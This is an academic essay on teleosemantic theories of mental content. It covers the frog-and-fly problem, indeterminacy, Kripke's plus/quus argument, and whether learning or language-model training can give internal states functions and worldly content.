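For the third step, Artiga compares the properties partly by their scope, which is the number of other properties on the list that each one helps to explain. His example is cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that can cause inflamed lungs and male infertility. The disease has the greatest scope of the three because it helps to explain both symptoms and neither symptom explains it. Being a mosquito helps to explain why something is small, flies, is nutritious and is not poisoned, so it has a scope of four. Being small explains none of the others. Artiga grants that flying has some explanatory value, because wings have helped mosquitoes to survive, but its scope is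 much smaller. The firing therefore means that there is a mosquito around.

Explanation here must be a relation between things in the world. If it depended on what someone finds helpful, the theory would again depend on an observer's interests. Artiga assumes that explanation is a relation of this kind, and points out that the selected-effects theory of function relies on the same assumption.

This version does not require the thing represented to be a homeostatic property cluster. In hot weather, honeybees collect water and spread it through the hive, where it cools the nest as it evaporates. Their success depended on the water being H₂O, being liquid, evaporating and cooling the nest. Being H₂O explains the other three properties, so the forager's state is about water. This fits biologists' description of the behaviour as "water foraging". If success depended on only one property, such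 as redness, the third step is unnecessary and that property is the content.

It is less clear how often a list would contain redness alone, because an animal's body seldom benefits from a thing's colour as such. The best examples may be inside perceptual systems. Papineau describes how one part of the visual system uses another's output to build a representation of an object. For this, it may need only information about an edge's position or a surface's colour.

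Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being a mosquito explains why something small and nutritious was present when a dragonfly caught a mosquito, but not when it caught an aphid, and the same goes for each other kind of prey. So the content is something like "there is a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", and so on through the other insects. Artiga thinks this is a reasonable result, and that "there is a bug" would be approximately right. But the insects on this list seem to be grouped by the fact that dragonflies could detect them, catch them and live on them. That is close to Agar's combined content, which would also apply to a suitable insect that no dragonfly had met before.

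A more basic problem is that the third step can choose "mosquito" only if the second step listed it. To explain how the motor system got dragonflies fed, we have to say that something nutritious was within reach and could be caught, but not obviously that it was a mosquito. Artiga correctly points out that some good explanations of the receiver's success mention mosquitoes, but his rule includes only what the least detailed explanation must mention. Martínez avoids this problem because his final cluster can include properties that were not in the seed.

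### A pellet, a lookalike and a newcomer

Three things other than flies might now set off the detector of frogs whose ancestors lived almost entirely on flies. The first is an inedible pellet. The second is an edible insect that looks like a fly and supplied a few of the ancestors' meals. The third is a nutritious species that also looks like a fly but arrives only after selection for the detector has ended.

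| What the frog snaps at | Agar | Martínez | Artiga |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pellet | Error | Error | Error |
| The edible lookalike | Correct | Error, unless it supplied enough past meals | Correct if the content lists it beside flies, otherwise an error |
| The nutritious newcomer | Correct | Error | Error |

All three theories agree with the common judgement that a pellet fools the frog. Artiga counts this in his theory's favour, because we can explain why toads snap at pellets and bits of cardboard by saying that the toads falsely represent a fly. Bergman reports Neander's complaint that this verdict means attributing an error to a system working as designed, but Papineau's point about sperm answers that complaint. But the content "fly" explains less of the behaviour than Artiga suggests. Ewert's toads preferred a stripe that moved lengthwise to the same stripe turned through a right angle,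 although neither was more of a fly than the other.

Whether a frog is wrong to eat a lookalike depends on how many its ancestors ate. Martínez allows a content such as "fly or beetle" if each kind played a large enough part in explaining why the frogs have the detector. In the earlier pond, insects other than flies supplied 80 of the 980 meals, or about 8 per cent. If that share is too small, a frog that eats one of these insects today is wrong, but it would be right if its ancestors had eaten enough of them. Martínez accepts that there may be borderline cases. Vagueness is common in language, so this is not a serious objection by itself, but it is odd that the truth of a signal should depend on this proportion.

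The newcomer is the hardest case for Martínez and Artiga. Suppose it replaces the flies completely. The frogs may then snap 1,000 times and get 1,000 meals, and every signal will be false. Papineau's thirsty monkey also succeeded with a false belief, but only once and by luck. These frogs succeed every time because things that look like this are good to eat, which is also why their ancestors succeeded.

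Martínez has a partial answer, because he allows contents to change. If frogs live on the new prey for long enough, and selection maintains the detector because of it, the state will come to mean the new prey. But this does not help if selection ended before the new prey arrived, because the new prey then plays no part in explaining why the frogs have the detector. Agar's theory, like any theory on which the content is food, has a more believable result here.

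### An accident of the place

The cases of the lookalike and the newcomer both suggest that the frog's ancestors may have lived among flies by accident. If an equally nutritious lookalike had lived in the pond instead, the same mechanism would have spread, and today's frogs would behave in the same way. On Martínez's and Artiga's theories, however, their state would have a different content.

Martínez discusses imaginary cases of this kind. Arete has inherited a mechanism that makes her grab and eat things that look like peaches. A planet called Cheap Earth has no peaches. It has a fruit called the cheap, which looks like a peach and is equally nutritious but has no connection with peaches. By strange coincidences, someone abducts Arete's ancestors in their sleep and leaves them on other planets. The table shows how the content of her state depends on where her ancestors ate.

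| What her ancestors ate | Content on Martínez's theory |
|---|---|
| Peaches in every generation | There is a peach around |
| Peaches in about half the generations, cheaps in the rest | There is a peach or a cheap around |
| Peaches at first, then only cheaps for a very long time | There is a cheap around |
| An unrelated fruit on a different planet in every generation | None |

In all four cases, the mechanism responds to the same things, causes the same behaviour and feeds its owners equally well. Agar's theory assigns the same content each time, roughly "there is something nutritious here that looks like a peach".

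Martínez accepts that in the last case Arete's state has no content, although the mechanism that produces it has the function of indicating nutritious, peachy-looking things. Only chance kept those properties together across generations, so there is no kind for the state to be about. He adds that such cases have most probably never occurred. That is a fair reply to the worry that real animals have states without content, but it does not answer the worry about accidents, because real frogs could easily have evolved among different prey.

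A defender of these theories could say that every historical theory allows mechanisms that work alike to differ in content, as Dennett's coin tester does when someone chooses it for use in Panama. But the owner in Panama wanted a different coin. In the frog's case, the two histories differ in a way that, as the pond of lookalikes suggested, had no effect on selection, and Martínez and Artiga make content depend on that difference.

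They could reply that something can explain a result even if a substitute would have done as well. If an ambulance gets a patient to hospital in time, it helps explain why she survived, even if another ambulance was close behind. In the same way, flies help explain why frogs have their detector. This is right, but the ambulance saved her by being quick, and its number plate made no difference. Similarly, flies seem to have helped frogs by being visible and nutritious, so we still need a reason to include the kind itself in the content.

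Martínez's view of kinds suggests a better reply. He takes the kind fly to be a concrete thing with a location in space and time, made up of particular instances and the process that links them, rather than a property that insects on another planet could share. The frog's state would then refer to flies much as the name "Mark Twain" refers to a man. A perfect double of Twain would not be Twain, and we don't think it arbitrary that the name belongs to the man who was actually there.

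But this reply makes the contents of simple states very local. Martínez thinks the closest a simple animal could come to representing water is representing something like "Earth water", because the water cycle explains why there is always more water nearby, and being H₂O does not. He also suggests that the kimus' state B means roughly "the top of this hill", because the hill's height explains why going towards red things at dawn took kimus away from snorfs. B is false when red light draws a kimu anywhere else, and Martínez accepts that B is false most of the time. If the kimus had evolved beside another hill, B would have been about that hill.

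The comparison with names is also weaker for frogs than for people. Someone who knows Twain can care whether the man at the door is really him, and can check. Nothing a frog does depends on whether its prey belongs to the kind that fed its ancestors. So flies may help explain how the detector evolved even if its signals can be true when no fly is present. The case for a narrower content like "fly" is better when an animal responds differently to members of the kind and to equally nutritious lookalikes, but then its behaviour already gives us a reason to prefer that content.

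## Could it be that there is no single correct content?

Millikan, Neander, Martínez and Artiga disagree about what the frog's state means, but they all try to find a single meaning. Dennett doubts that there has to be one. In the chapter about the coin tester, he argues that when two readings of a biological function are equally well supported, no further fact makes one of them right. He says the same about content because he thinks it depends on function.

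The claim that there is no single correct content is stronger than the claim that we can't find out what it is. Biologists may never learn whether feathers first spread because they kept animals warm, but presumably there is a fact about it. In the invented pond, we had a complete record of snaps and meals, and several descriptions still fitted. If function depends only on such a history, more research will not settle which description is correct.

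### Glug

Dennett extends the claim to people. He imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for an invisible, explosive gas that they sometimes find in their marshes. The gas they find has always been methane. When visitors show them some acetylene, the tribespeople, who know no chemistry, call it glug. Have they made a mistake?

Methane and the wider class of gaseous hydrocarbons, which includes methane, acetylene and propane, are both natural kinds, classes that exist whether or not anyone has a word for them. We therefore can't choose between the two by asking which is a real kind, and nothing in the tribe's past behaviour or present dispositions favours either. In the terms used for the frog, methane is the historical subclass and gaseous hydrocarbons are the wider class. Dennett concludes that there is no fact about which of the two the tribe's beliefs are about. If we taught the tribe chemistry,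 they would have to start meaning one or the other, but this would not reveal what they had meant before.

Hilary Putnam and other realists about content think there is a fact about what the word means, though they disagree about whether the tribe is better placed than the visitors to know it. Martínez's approach would presumably favour methane, since the gas in the marshes was methane. There are also more candidates than Dennett's two. If the word survived because it helped people avoid explosions, the reward-relevant class is explosive gases. That class includes hydrogen, which is not a hydrocarbon.

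The members of the tribe have beliefs and desires, so Dennett does not limit indeterminacy to simple minds. He thinks we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean. Other philosophers who accept indeterminacy in frogs have mostly tried to avoid extending it to human thought.

### Papineau's earlier view

In 1998 Papineau held that a state has a definite content only if it belongs to a network of beliefs and desires, so simple animals that lack beliefs and desires have no states with definite contents. He dropped this requirement in his 2016 theory.

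Papineau's 1998 view requires a true belief to ensure the satisfaction of any desire it combines with, which Bergman thinks is too strict. The view also requires desires to have definite contents of their own, and Peter Schulte has argued that Papineau does not show how they get them. But Papineau also sketched a different argument for indeterminacy, which Bergman develops. It starts from the fact that people disagree about what simple creatures represent.

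### Disagreement as evidence

To choose between theories of content, we need some independent idea of what a correct theory would say about the frog. Bergman argues that we don't have one. Theorists' intuitions about the frog differ, and general ideas about the purpose of content don't settle the matter. One idea is that content should make sense of behaviour, which favours "fly" over "small, dark, moving thing". But it favours "fly that is not poisonous" even more, which many find implausible. Another is that content should reflect what an animal can tell apart, which favours "small, dark, moving thing". Theorists disagree about how much weight to give each idea.

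Theorists disagree about what the frog represents, but nobody thinks it represents distant helicopters. The serious candidates form a series that Neander described, in which the frog tracks small, dark, moving things in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to track food. Bergman explains the disagreement by proposing that the frog's state really is subject to several standards, one for each candidate, and that different theorists have picked out different ones. He calls this view indeterminacy realism.

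Disagreement by itself is weak evidence that a question has no answer. Philosophers have disagreed about free will for centuries, and few conclude that there is no right answer. Schulte's test of fit with scientific explanations also does not depend on intuition. But its result for toads seemed to vary with the question we asked about them, as Bergman's view would lead us to expect.

On this view, the frog's state has all the contents in the series rather than none. Donald Davidson had made the milder claim that different interpretations can describe a single human state of mind equally well, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings describe a single temperature. Bergman, by contrast, holds that a complete description of the frog's state must list all its contents. He points out that other theories already allow more than one content. Millikan gives simple signals both a descriptive and a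 directive content, and Gunnar Björnsson holds that the judgement that rain is likely has two contents, that it will rain and that one's evidence supports this.

### Is it like vagueness?

If a state can have several contents, we might worry that it could mean anything. Bergman responded in 2021 by comparing the frog's state with a vague word. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but people communicate well with the word "bald" because there is only a limited range of ways to make it precise. Applying it to a man with a full head of hair, or to an electron, would be wrong. The frog's state also has a limited range of candidate contents. Suppose a talking frog heard a sentence that could mean either "there is a fly over there" or "there is a small, dark, moving thing over there". A more precise sentence would be more useful, but the frog could still act on this one.

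In a later paper, Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, defines the phenomenon more exactly and largely gives up the comparison. Let C(P) be the condition that a theory says a state must meet to have the content P. The state's indeterminacy profile is then the set of all the contents whose conditions it meets:

profile(X) = {P : X meets C(P)}.

A theory is indeterminate if it gives any state a profile with two or more members. On a crude theory, for example, a thought might be about whatever facts helped to cause it. Bergman's thought that his mother is tall would then be about her being 180 cm tall, and also about his being at his parents' house for Christmas, which led him to think about her height. It would not be about the first man on the moon. So even a very bad theory can limit a state's profile.

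Profiles don't seem to explain vagueness. The profile of "my mother is tall" might include "she is at least 179.9 cm tall", "she is at least 180.0 cm tall" and "she is at least 180.1 cm tall". But a profile is a set, so each content is either in it or not, and there seems to be no sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable ways of making "tall" precise. Giving the sentence two profiles, say {P, Q} and {Q, S}, wouldn't help, because a sentence with both would meet the conditions for P, Q and S, and so would have the single profile {P, Q, S}.

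Bergman prefers an explanation he finds in Millikan. People have used "tall" successfully for things close enough to a clear case, and what counts as close enough is itself vague. So for any exact height, it may be unsettled whether "tall" meets the condition for having that content. The frog's state, by contrast, definitely meets the conditions for several contents. Bergman concludes that vagueness is most likely a different phenomenon from the frog's indeterminacy. He therefore loses an example of harmless indeterminacy that most philosophers already accepted, though the talking frog example doesn't depend on it.

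### Two tests for an indeterminate theory

Bergman proposes judging indeterminate theories by the same two criteria as other theories of content. A theory is theoretically adequate if it explains how content can play the roles we expect of it. Content should set a standard that a state can fail to meet, it should make sense of behaviour, and a state should carry information about what it represents. A theory is extensionally adequate if it accounts well for the contents that people attribute before they have a theory.

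According to Bergman, an indeterminate content can set a standard because each member of the profile sets its own standard. The table applies this to a simplified profile for the frog.

| What sets off the frog's state | "Small, dark, moving thing" | "Fly" | "Food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small, dark, edible beetle | Correct | Error | Correct |
| A fly too diseased to nourish the frog | Correct | Correct | Error |
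| A pellet | Correct | Error | Error |
| An experimenter's hand, if the frog has brain damage | Error | Error | Error |

A response can then be right in some respects and wrong in others, and some mistakes are worse than others. Snapping at a pellet, for example, is a worse mistake than snapping at a beetle. But the beetle and the diseased fly each meet a different pair of standards, so we can't always say which of two mistakes is worse. Goode and Griffiths called this sort of indeterminacy harmless, but left it unclear whether a frog that snaps at an inedible speck is wrong. Bergman can answer that the frog is right in one respect and wrong in others.

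One objection is that representing correctly means representing truly, and philosophers usually take truth to be all or nothing. Bergman suggests that correctness and truth may be different, but he accepts that he would then have to explain how we manage to call a sentence true when it goes with several contents, some of which may be false.

He thinks the other two kinds of work are easier to account for. As Martínez's comparison of the candidates suggested, "insect" explains the snap better, while "speck" is what the state more reliably indicates, so the whole profile is more informative than either content alone. This works because the candidates are compatible, whereas a state could not be evidence for both "there is an insect" and "there is no insect".

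Extensional adequacy may even favour the indeterminate theory, which can explain why different people attribute different contents to the frog. The theory has more difficulty explaining why each philosopher or scientist nearly always attributes just one. To explain this, Bergman borrows Frances Egan's idea that such attributions are practical tools for researchers. As with Goode and Griffiths's ecologist and neuroanatomist, researchers' purposes would affect which content they mention, but the frog's history would still determine which contents the state has.

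The version of teleosemantics that Bergman tests also includes the image on the frog's retina in the profile, a content most theorists find highly implausible. He leaves open whether to accept this result or narrow the theory. Narrowing it would presumably take something like Neander's second clause or Schulte's constancy condition, so accepting indeterminacy does not by itself remove the distality problem.

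### Why beliefs might be more definite

It is much harder to accept that our own beliefs have several contents at once. Bergman agrees that they generally don't, and argues that the same simple version of teleosemantics can explain why. The frog's state connects a few kinds of stimulus with one kind of action, but beliefs have many sources and many uses. You might come to believe that there is a fly in the kitchen because you hear buzzing, because you see a speck on the window, or because someone tells you. Since no single stimulus normally produces the belief, it can't be about its normal stimulus. You might then close the door, cover a cake or look for a newspaper. Since the belief doesn't guide just one action, its content can't be what one particular action requires. That leaves the condition that all these uses depend on, which is that there is a fly in the kitchen.

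Someone could say that the belief is about a long disjunction of stimuli. Bergman follows Dretske and answers this by appealing to learning. He imagines a frog that finds pellets unpleasant to swallow and learns to ignore specks that follow the pop of an air gun. If its state meant "small, dark, moving thing", the frog would now fail to represent things that were there, although it had become better at telling what it could eat. It seems more natural to say that the state was about flies or edible things all along. Schulte pointed out to Bergman that the content might instead change from one disjunction to another as the frog learns.

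The glug case is a problem for the other half of the argument. The tribe might learn about glug from a flash of flame or a neighbour's warning, and might use the belief to put out a torch or choose another path. But each of these uses would probably have succeeded just as well if the marsh had contained some other gaseous hydrocarbon. The uses therefore share at least two conditions, "there is methane" and "there is a gaseous hydrocarbon", and their variety doesn't help us choose between them. It would help if the tribe had a lamp that worked only with methane. Bergman's argument thus seems better at separating a thing from its signs than at separating a historical subclass from a wider class.

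### Plus and quus

In 1982 Saul Kripke published an argument, inspired by Wittgenstein, that threatens definite content everywhere. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic says that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise.

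Every sum you have ever done fits both rules. If you reply that you intended to add, the sceptic will ask what made it an intention to add and not to "quadd". Your disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle which rule you meant, because you are also disposed to make mistakes when you are tired, and a disposition to give an answer doesn't make it the right one. The sceptic is asking what makes it true that you meant plus, not how you know it, and claims that nothing about you does, including anything you could find by introspection.

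The frog's history fits two rules, but Kripke's problem is worse. For any answer you might give to a new sum, some rule fits both that answer and all your past ones, so past use alone does not limit what you could mean. Millikan replies that the correct rule must explain past success as well as fit it. In 2021, Bergman accepted this as a reason to think that the frog's state has only a few candidate contents.

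His later paper makes that less certain. The ancestors' successes before time t also fit the pattern "an insect before t, or a pellet after t if a kind researcher then feeds the frog", and Bergman admits that one could use this pattern to explain them. To exclude it, he relies on a distinction between natural and contrived resemblances, which he does not analyse but says philosophers need for many other purposes. That is reasonable, but it means that selection history alone does not keep the list of candidates short. The distinction also does not help with "glug", since both candidates are natural kinds.

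Bergman considers a related objection from Martínez, about the belief that there was food in the Pinatubo volcano while it was erupting. Nobody could have used this belief to get food. So if content depends on what explains success, different rules could give the same contents for beliefs about all the places where people do find food, but different contents for the belief about the volcano. Yet the belief's meaning seems clear. Bergman is optimistic that teleosemantics can deal with such beliefs, but leaves the defence for another occasion.

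### Do current theories meet Kripke's challenge?

In her University of Milan doctoral dissertation, *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, Papic asks whether newer theories of content do any better. She draws three requirements from Kripke: a theory must give each representation the right extension (the range of things it applies to), explain how uses can be correct or incorrect, and avoid relying on other states that already have content. She concludes that none of the theories she examines succeeds.

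Two of Papic's targets are rivals of teleosemantics. On some causal theories of reference, a word for a kind of thing gets its meaning from causal contact with a sample when someone introduces the word. Papic objects that many of the sample's properties are causally relevant, so the contact doesn't determine which one matters. Other theories base content on what it is like to have an experience. Papic considers a series of colours in which each shade looks the same as the next. If each experience has the same content as the next, the first and last should too, although they plainly differ. These experience-based theories do not try to reduce content to natural facts, so she thinks the difficulty is not limited to naturalistic theories.

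Papic grants that functions may give teleosemantics a plausible account of error, but finds that it still does not deliver determinate contents. Bergman could accept this verdict about frogs. Papic further objects that even if teleosemantics solved the indeterminacy problem, it couldn't properly describe rational thought, because the contents it assigns differ from the ones we take ourselves to have. Jones, the traveller to Twin Earth, can illustrate the worry. Suppose that after many years there, his new thoughts are about schmorses, while his memories are still about horses. He might combine the two in an argument that looks valid to him but isn't, even though he has reasoned as carefully as anyone could.

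Millikan would reject the assumption behind this objection, since she denies that thinkers have privileged access to what they mean. Papic takes Kripke's argument to show only that nobody has yet found a theory that works, not that every possible theory fails.

### Where indeterminacy could stop

For indeterminacy to be limited to simple animals, human beliefs would need more than varied sources and uses. Some of those uses would have to succeed because of one candidate content and not another, as a lamp that worked only with methane would. The difference between natural and contrived rules would have to be independent of our interests, or the theory would be circular. And the rule that gives everyday beliefs their contents would have to extend to thoughts that nobody could successfully act on. Papineau suggests that people combine old concepts in new ways, which might explain the belief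 about the volcano if the concepts "food" and "in" already have definite contents.

Even if all this is true, there is probably no sharp boundary between frogs and people. According to Bergman, real frogs use several visual cues, adjust their strike to the distance and angle of the prey, and can learn a little by habituation. If this sort of variety makes content definite, content should become more definite by degrees, and some human thoughts may never be completely definite. That would be a much milder result than Kripke's. It might not be settled whether the tribe's belief that there is glug on the path is about methane or about gaseous hydrocarbons, but the belief would still be false if there was only mist there.

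## Can learning or training give a state its function?

Our evolutionary ancestors never saw traffic lights, so natural selection can't have favoured a brain state for tracking them. If natural selection were the only source of functions, teleosemantics would have trouble explaining how animals represent anything new in their surroundings. Most versions therefore also allow functions to come from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "some other similar process". Learning is the usual candidate, and philosophers now disagree about whether training artificial neural networks is another.

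### Reward in place of offspring

Dretske gave learning the central role in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. Suppose a hungry rat occasionally presses a lever for no particular reason, and pressing brings food only when a lamp is lit. The rat already has a brain state, L, that occurs when the lamp is lit, but at first L has no effect on its movements. Each time the rat presses while the lamp is lit, food follows and strengthens the connection between L and pressing, until eventually L makes the rat press.

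In Dretske's terms, conditioning has recruited L as a cause of pressing because of what L indicates, so L acquires the function of indicating that the lamp is lit. If a reflection later triggers L, L misrepresents the lamp as lit. Food has the role that offspring have in natural selection, since L's past relation to the lamp explains why L now causes pressing.

Dretske thought that learning could explain why an individual animal is wired as it is, and that natural selection could not. Selection explains why there are frogs that snap, but on his view it doesn't explain why a detector makes this particular frog snap, because the frog's genes wired it that way. But what L indicated to a particular rat does explain that rat's wiring. Dennett saw no reason to treat the two cases differently when it comes to content. If a state can gain content within a lifetime by being rewarded for what it indicates,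 an innate state should be able to gain content by being selected for what it indicates over many lifetimes. Dennett seems right, because Dretske's contrast concerns what explains an individual's behaviour, and a state could have content even if that content didn't explain why its owner is wired as it is.

Fodor's objection is to Dretske's earlier proposal, from 1981, that a state means whatever it carried information about during a learning period. Suppose Joan learned to recognise cats from a parent who pointed only at cats. During those lessons, her state R carried the information that a cat was present, so when a fox causes R years later, R is false. Fodor replied that no principled line separates learning from use, since parents correct children for years and adults keep learning. If Joan were still learning when the fox caused R, the fox would become part of what R means. He added that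 a small fox would also have caused R during the lessons if one had walked past, so even then R carried only the information that a cat or a small fox was present.

Recruitment by reward handles both points better. It doesn't need a date on which learning ends, because the function depends on which occasions strengthened the connection, and it can shift gradually as new rewards replace old ones. Reward also depends on what is really there. A red torch might have set off the rat's L during training, but pressing would not then have brought food, so the connection would have weakened. This reply works whenever reward treats two things differently, but not otherwise.

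### Selection among connections in the brain

Garson has proposed a definition of function that covers learning directly. Under this definition, a function of a thing is an activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. "Differential retention" means that some items last while others disappear. In newborn mammals, for example, several nerve cells connect to the same muscle fibre, and the connections compete until only one is left. The remaining connection does not reproduce, but it lasted because of what it did. Garson calls this kind of process neural selection.

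The words "within a population" exclude cases like rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks that resisting the waves is their function. Garson argues that the rocks do not form a population, because the survival of one does not affect another's chances. Connections that compete for the same muscle fibre do affect one another's chances.

In a 2019 article, Garson and Papineau used neural selection to explain how a brain can represent things its owner's ancestors never encountered. If reward keeps some neural connections and eliminates their rivals, a state can acquire the function of guiding behaviour towards traffic lights in the same sense that a heart has the function of pumping. They began with a simple perceptual case and sketched how the account might extend to concepts. This supplements Papineau's suggestion that people combine old concepts in new ways. Combination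 needs parts that already have contents, and neural selection could supply new parts.

The answer depends on how brains learn. Conditioning might work by gradually strengthening one connection without weakening any competing connection. A rat conditioned this way would learn just as much, but it is less clear that anything in its brain would have undergone selection in Garson's sense.

### Shea's account of success

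Nicholas Shea's theory, which he calls varitel semantics, makes less depend on competition. He first asks what tasks a system performs. An outcome counts as one of its tasks if it is both robust and stabilised. It is robust if the system brings it about from a range of starting points and in a range of conditions, as a rat may reach a lever from any corner of its cage. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes three processes that can stabilise an outcome:

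1. Natural selection spreads the disposition to produce the outcome.
2. The outcome helps an individual to survive, and its disposition to produce that outcome survives with it.
3. Feedback reinforces behaviour that leads to the outcome.

Getting food can meet all three conditions. The second condition does not require rivals or descendants, and the third applies to the rat pressing its lever. Shea also counts outcomes that a designer intended, so his account covers many machines.

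The next step is to find internal states whose relation to the world explains how the system succeeds. The relation may be a correlation, like the one between L and the lamp, or a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside. The standard example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a certain place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another, so the pattern of connections works like a map. According to several models that Williams cites, a rat can find the shortest route to a goal by going through this pattern while standing still. The better the pattern matches the layout of the cage, the better the route, so the match helps explain the rat's success.

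This approach rules out describing the frog's task as catching little black flying things, the class that triggers snapping. Williams, following Shea, says that snapping became stable because little black flying things tended to be flies, or nutritious objects. A snap therefore fails if it catches something that is not a fly, or not nutritious. But this wording leaves open whether the task is to catch flies (the historical subclass) or nutritious objects (the reward-relevant class).

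### A red light that always came with a tone

Suppose a feeder releases a pellet if a rat presses a lever while a red light is on. The experimenter has wired a tone to the same switch, so the tone sounds exactly when the light is on. Training consists of 100 periods with both the light and the tone and 100 with neither. The rat learns to press when both are on and collects 100 pellets. During training, "the red light is on", "the tone is sounding" and "pressing will bring food" are true on exactly the same occasions.

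Suppose two rats have this record, but only the light produces R, the state that leads to pressing, in the first rat, and only the tone produces it in the second. This can happen because animals trained with two signals at once often come to respond mainly to one, an effect psychologists call overshadowing. The experimenter disconnects the tone from the switch and sounds it alone. The second rat presses and gets nothing. Was its state R false?

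The example is invented, and the table applies each theory's principles to it.

| Theory | What R means in the rat that follows the light | What R means in the rat that follows the tone | Is R false when the tone sounds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Light, tone or food on offer | Light, tone or food on offer | Not settled |
| Millikan, Papineau | Pressing will bring food | Pressing will bring food | Yes |
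| Neander, extended to learned states | The red light is on | The tone is sounding | No |
| Martínez, Artiga | The switch is on | The switch is on | Yes |
| Shea | Probably that pressing will bring food | Probably that pressing will bring food | Yes |

Dretske hoped that learning would make content determinate, so his answer is the most disappointing: R indicated all three conditions with a probability of 1 throughout training. We could say that conditioning recruited R because R indicated whatever made pressing successful, but that adds Millikan's principle to his. On Martínez's and Artiga's theories, the content is whatever explains why light, tone and food went together, which here is the switch. Shea looks for the relation that most directly explains the rat's success at getting food, which seems to be the correlation between R and food being on offer.

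The tone-following rat is in the same position as the frog. It would not have pressed without the tone, and pressing would have brought no food without the light. Since both properties made a difference, Sober's test rules out neither.

Learning does have one advantage over natural selection, in that the experimenter can continue the training. In 100 further periods, the experimenter could present the light alone in half and the tone alone in the other half, giving food only for presses while the light is on. A rat that learned to follow the light would then have a history that counted against R being about the tone. But "the red light is on" and "pressing will bring food" would still be true at the same times, and separating them would take further training. It is also unclear whether the new training would reveal what R had meant or change it. The same question arises for Bergman's frog,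 which learned to ignore pellets from an air gun.

### Does training count as selection?

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. A large language model is a network of this kind that engineers train on an enormous quantity of text. It receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The training procedure then compares these probabilities with the token that really came next. If the model gave that token a probability of p, its loss, or error score, is

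loss = −ln p.

A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. The procedure changes each weight w a little in the direction that would have reduced the loss:

new w = w − η × (∂loss/∂w),

where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this over vast numbers of passages.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection, in which weights that reduce prediction error are more likely to persist, much as traits that increase fitness are. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares training, which builds organised sentences out of associations between tokens, to evolution, which builds organisms out of genes.

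The comparison is loose in that natural selection works on actual variants, some of which die out, while the procedure above normally adjusts a single network. It calculates which change would help without first trying the alternatives. Training therefore doesn't require a population in which some weights survive at the expense of others, so it is doubtful that training confers functions under Garson's definition.

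But teleosemantics may not need a population. It needs a state's past effects to explain why the state is there now, and training seems to meet that requirement. Training is also a clear case of Shea's third process, learning from feedback. Requiring feedback would also exclude the rocks on the beach, since nothing adjusts a rock according to how well it has resisted the waves.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who have worked out the fullest teleosemantic account of language models, take this broader view. In the first version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), they suggested that learning might be enough even without selection. The final version (2026) requires a history of selection. In a blog post about the paper, they explain that this selection can happen through evolution, learning or training, so the change may be mostly in wording.

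If feedback is enough to give a state its function, some very simple devices may have states with functions. In a comment on that post, Wojciech Kryszak points to the controllers that engineers tune to keep a machine steady, whose internal states are also there because they guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they deny that having states with content implies having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

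### Is next-word prediction about the world?

Even if training confers functions, a network trained on text might have functions that concern only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's name for this difficulty is based on Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" of 1990. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to other entries, never to the things the words are about.

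Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. They think language models meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who write the text the models are trained on live in the world, and what they write depends partly on how the world is. Similarly, most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because other people have told us about it.

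The second condition is harder to meet. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and whether it succeeds depends only on the text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard the news and most still write "Warsaw". A model without new training completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to state the capital, but succeeded if its task is to give the most probable next word. Williams argues that prediction training stabilises only the second kind of success, because it does not penalise a false but probable continuation.

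Patrick Butlin drew a sceptical conclusion from considerations like these in 2021, though he has since modified his view. Grindrod's *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) gives a further argument for Butlin's original conclusion. If engineers trained a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words referred to nothing, the model would presumably become just as good at predicting the next word. Prediction training therefore does not seem to give a model any function that involves the world.

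This argument shows that a model can learn to predict text without tracking anything outside the text, but some models may still track such things. Where text depends on facts, tracking those facts may be a good way to predict the text, and training could then favour internal states for tracking them. Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example is a network that other researchers trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. It had no information about the board or the rules, but it developed internal states that correspond to the positions of the pieces and affect which moves it predicts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively than elsewhere in their argument, that the model acquired the further function of predicting legal moves, because learning the rules was the most efficient way to reduce its errors.

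Neander's idea that a system can respond to one thing by responding to another helps distinguish the task of the whole network from the function of one of its parts. The network may be for predicting tokens, while one of its internal states is for tracking the board as a means of doing that. Similarly, a frog's visual system can be for detecting things in the pond even though selection favours it only because detecting them helps the frog to reproduce. But the moves so far determine the position on the board, so the state's function might instead be to summarise those moves. A record of training alone would not be enough to tell which function it has.

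### Testing for a map of the world

Williams proposes experiments that could help with this choice. Researchers have found many structural correspondences inside language models. In one study, words for similar colours produced similar patterns of activity, and in another, activity along certain directions matched the order of historical events. But almost any two complicated things correspond in some way. Distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but the patterns would not represent the asteroids. When the statistics of language mirror the world, a correspondence also has a rival explanation. The model may be using the pattern in which people write "turquoise" and "navy", and its activity may match the colours only because that pattern does.

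Williams therefore asks whether later processing in the network depends on the internal relations in the correspondence, and whether the network's success depends on how closely those relations match the world.

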